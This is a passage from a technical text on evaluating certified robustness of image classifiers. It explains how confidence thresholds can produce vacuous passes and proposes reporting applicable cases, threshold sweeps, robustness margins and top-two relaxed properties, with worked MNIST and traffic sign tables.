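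They therefore judge networks by verified robust accuracy, also called certified accuracy. An input that receives ⊥ counts in the total but not as a success, so a network that always abstains scores zero.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) likewise counts abstentions as failures in its certified accuracy. The classifier abstains if the vote among noisy copies of the input is too close.

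The measure is still used. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, certify image classifiers that add random noise inside the network. When they added the noise after the first attention block, ordinary accuracy on house numbers was as high as without noise, at every noise level. But they had no limit on how much a change in the image could affect that layer, so they could certify nothing, which makes certified accuracy zero.

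We can apply the same idea to strong robustness by counting a test input as a success only if the network classifies it correctly with a confidence of at least τ1 and the verifier proves the requirement on its neighbours. All test inputs stay in the denominator. Raising τ1 can then never improve the score, so excluding difficult seeds brings no benefit.

These scores don't penalise a network that always gives the same answer. Such a network is robust to any perturbation, and its certified accuracy can equal the share of the most common class. That share is 10% on CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common, but about 95% on the law student data. Printing the share next to the score therefore helps.

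### A report for the 90 MNIST queries

A single score doesn't show why cases passed or failed, so a paper should also report the counts behind it. The table below shows a suggested format, filled in for the MNIST queries in the main strong robustness experiment.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property and tolerance | Strong robustness, ε of 0.03 and 0.05 |
| Thresholds | τ1 of 57.5%; τ2 of 30%, 35% and 40% |
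| Basis for τ1 | Average seed confidence over four image collections |
| Coverage on test images | Unknown |
| Seeds that reach τ1 | 0 of 45 (15 images on three networks) |
| Vacuous passes | 90 |
| Applicable cases | 0 |
| Safe share of applicable cases | Undefined |
| Same queries under standard robustness | 63 safe, 18 unsafe, 9 timeouts |
| Witness | None |

The result "100% safe" becomes "0 applicable cases". Nobody could mistake this for evidence of robustness.

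An undefined safe share is different from a safe share of 0%. For the traffic sign networks, with τ2 at 30%, all 45 cases were applicable, 42 were unsafe and three timed out. Their safe share among applicable cases is therefore between 0% and 6.7%, depending on how the timeouts would have turned out. That is a finding about those networks, while the undefined share for MNIST means only that the experiment didn't test the MNIST networks.

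In the MNIST rerun with τ1 at 22%, the safe share among applicable cases was 0% at the two higher values of τ2.

If a paper pools several collections, it should add up the applicable cases and list the vacuous ones in a separate column. The 90 MNIST cases would then not affect the pooled safe share.

### Showing the results for every threshold

Plotting results over a range of thresholds shows whether a good result depends on one particular choice. For strong robustness, this requires no extra verification, because τ1 affects only which seeds the property covers. The verifier can check the requirement on the neighbours once for each seed, and researchers can then apply any τ1 to the stored verdicts.

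For example, the five invented seeds from the discussion of threshold selection have confidences of 62%, 70%, 78%, 85% and 93%, and the first two are not robust.

| τ1 | Applicable seeds | Safe | Share of applicable seeds | Share of all seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 65% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| 71% | 3 | 3 | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% |
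| 95% | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% |

The full table shows that the result at 71% is perfect only because the failing seeds become exempt, while the number of safe seeds stays at three. The last column never rises because it counts exempt seeds as failures.

For relaxed robustness, two numbers per seed are enough to plot the result at every confidence threshold: the highest confidence of any misclassified neighbour, and the highest confidence of any neighbour, including the seed. The property fails at thresholds up to the first number, holds non-vacuously between the two, and holds vacuously above the second.

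For the one-dimensional network with seed 0.5, a tolerance of 1.5 and a domain from −2 to 2, these numbers are 73.1% and 88.1%. So a pass at 75% or 85% has some content, but a pass at 90% is vacuous. If the most confident neighbour is misclassified, the two numbers are equal and the seed can pass only vacuously.

Finding both numbers exactly may take many queries, but published results often narrow them down. For the horse photograph, the verifier proved relaxed robustness at 80%, and the seed's confidence is 85.64%. Every threshold from 80% to 85.64% must therefore give a substantive pass.

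### Measures without a confidence threshold

Leaving confidence out of the property can also avoid the problem. Bosman and colleagues proposed robustness distributions, which record how large a perturbation each input can withstand. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, builds on this work and defines an input's critical epsilon as the largest perturbation size at which the input is still robust. The distribution shows, for every perturbation size, the share of inputs with a smaller critical epsilon.

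In their invented example, 5% of inputs have a critical epsilon below 0.44, and 92% have one below 2. A paper that tested only a tolerance of 2 would report that 8% of inputs are robust. The robustness margin is instead the tolerance that corresponds to a chosen acceptable share of failures. If that share is 5%, the margin is 0.44.

A low-confidence network can't pass vacuously on this measure, because the neighbours must get the same class as the seed whatever the network's confidence. Changing the temperature has no effect either. But the distribution includes only inputs that the network classifies correctly. A network that gives every input the same class is robust at every tolerance on the few inputs it gets right, so its margin is unlimited. A report therefore has to give accuracy alongside the margin, just as it has to give coverage alongside a confidence-based result.

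The distribution also takes more computation. If we search for each critical epsilon by repeatedly halving a range from 0 to 0.2 until we know it to within 0.002, we need about seven verifier queries per image instead of one. If a query times out, we get only a lower limit on that image's critical epsilon.

Kielhöfer and colleagues tested two ways to estimate the margin from a sample. One makes no assumption about how critical epsilons are distributed and needed at least 200 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks. The other assumes a log-normal distribution and needed about 100. With fewer than 20 images, the first method was too variable to be useful, so the 15 MNIST images in the competition benchmark would be too few for it.

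Confidence was added partly to exempt ambiguous images, which robustness distributions don't do. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) relaxes the property differently, by looking at the top few classes instead of only the first. In the version that Afzal and colleagues tested, a neighbour passes if it has the same top class as the seed or the same top two classes in either order. A 7 that becomes a 9 is acceptable if 7 and 9 are the top two classes for both images.

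| Property on the 90 MNIST queries | Safe | Unsafe | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 63 | 18 | 9 |
| Same top class or same top two | 74 | 9 | 7 |
| Strong robustness, τ1 = 57.5% | 90 (all vacuous) | 0 | 0 |

The top-two version halves the number of unsafe verdicts without exempting any seed, and its results don't depend on the scale of the logits. It can become trivial too if it is extended to too many classes. With ten classes, a rule that accepts any output with the same top ten would pass every input.

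Afzal and colleagues left the traffic signs out of this comparison because the seeds have 100% confidence and every other class has 0%. They treated these cases as inapplicable instead of counting them as safe, and the vacuous MNIST passes should be reported the same way. But the exclusion may have been unnecessary, because softmax values that round to 0% can come from different logits, so there is usually a second-placed class.
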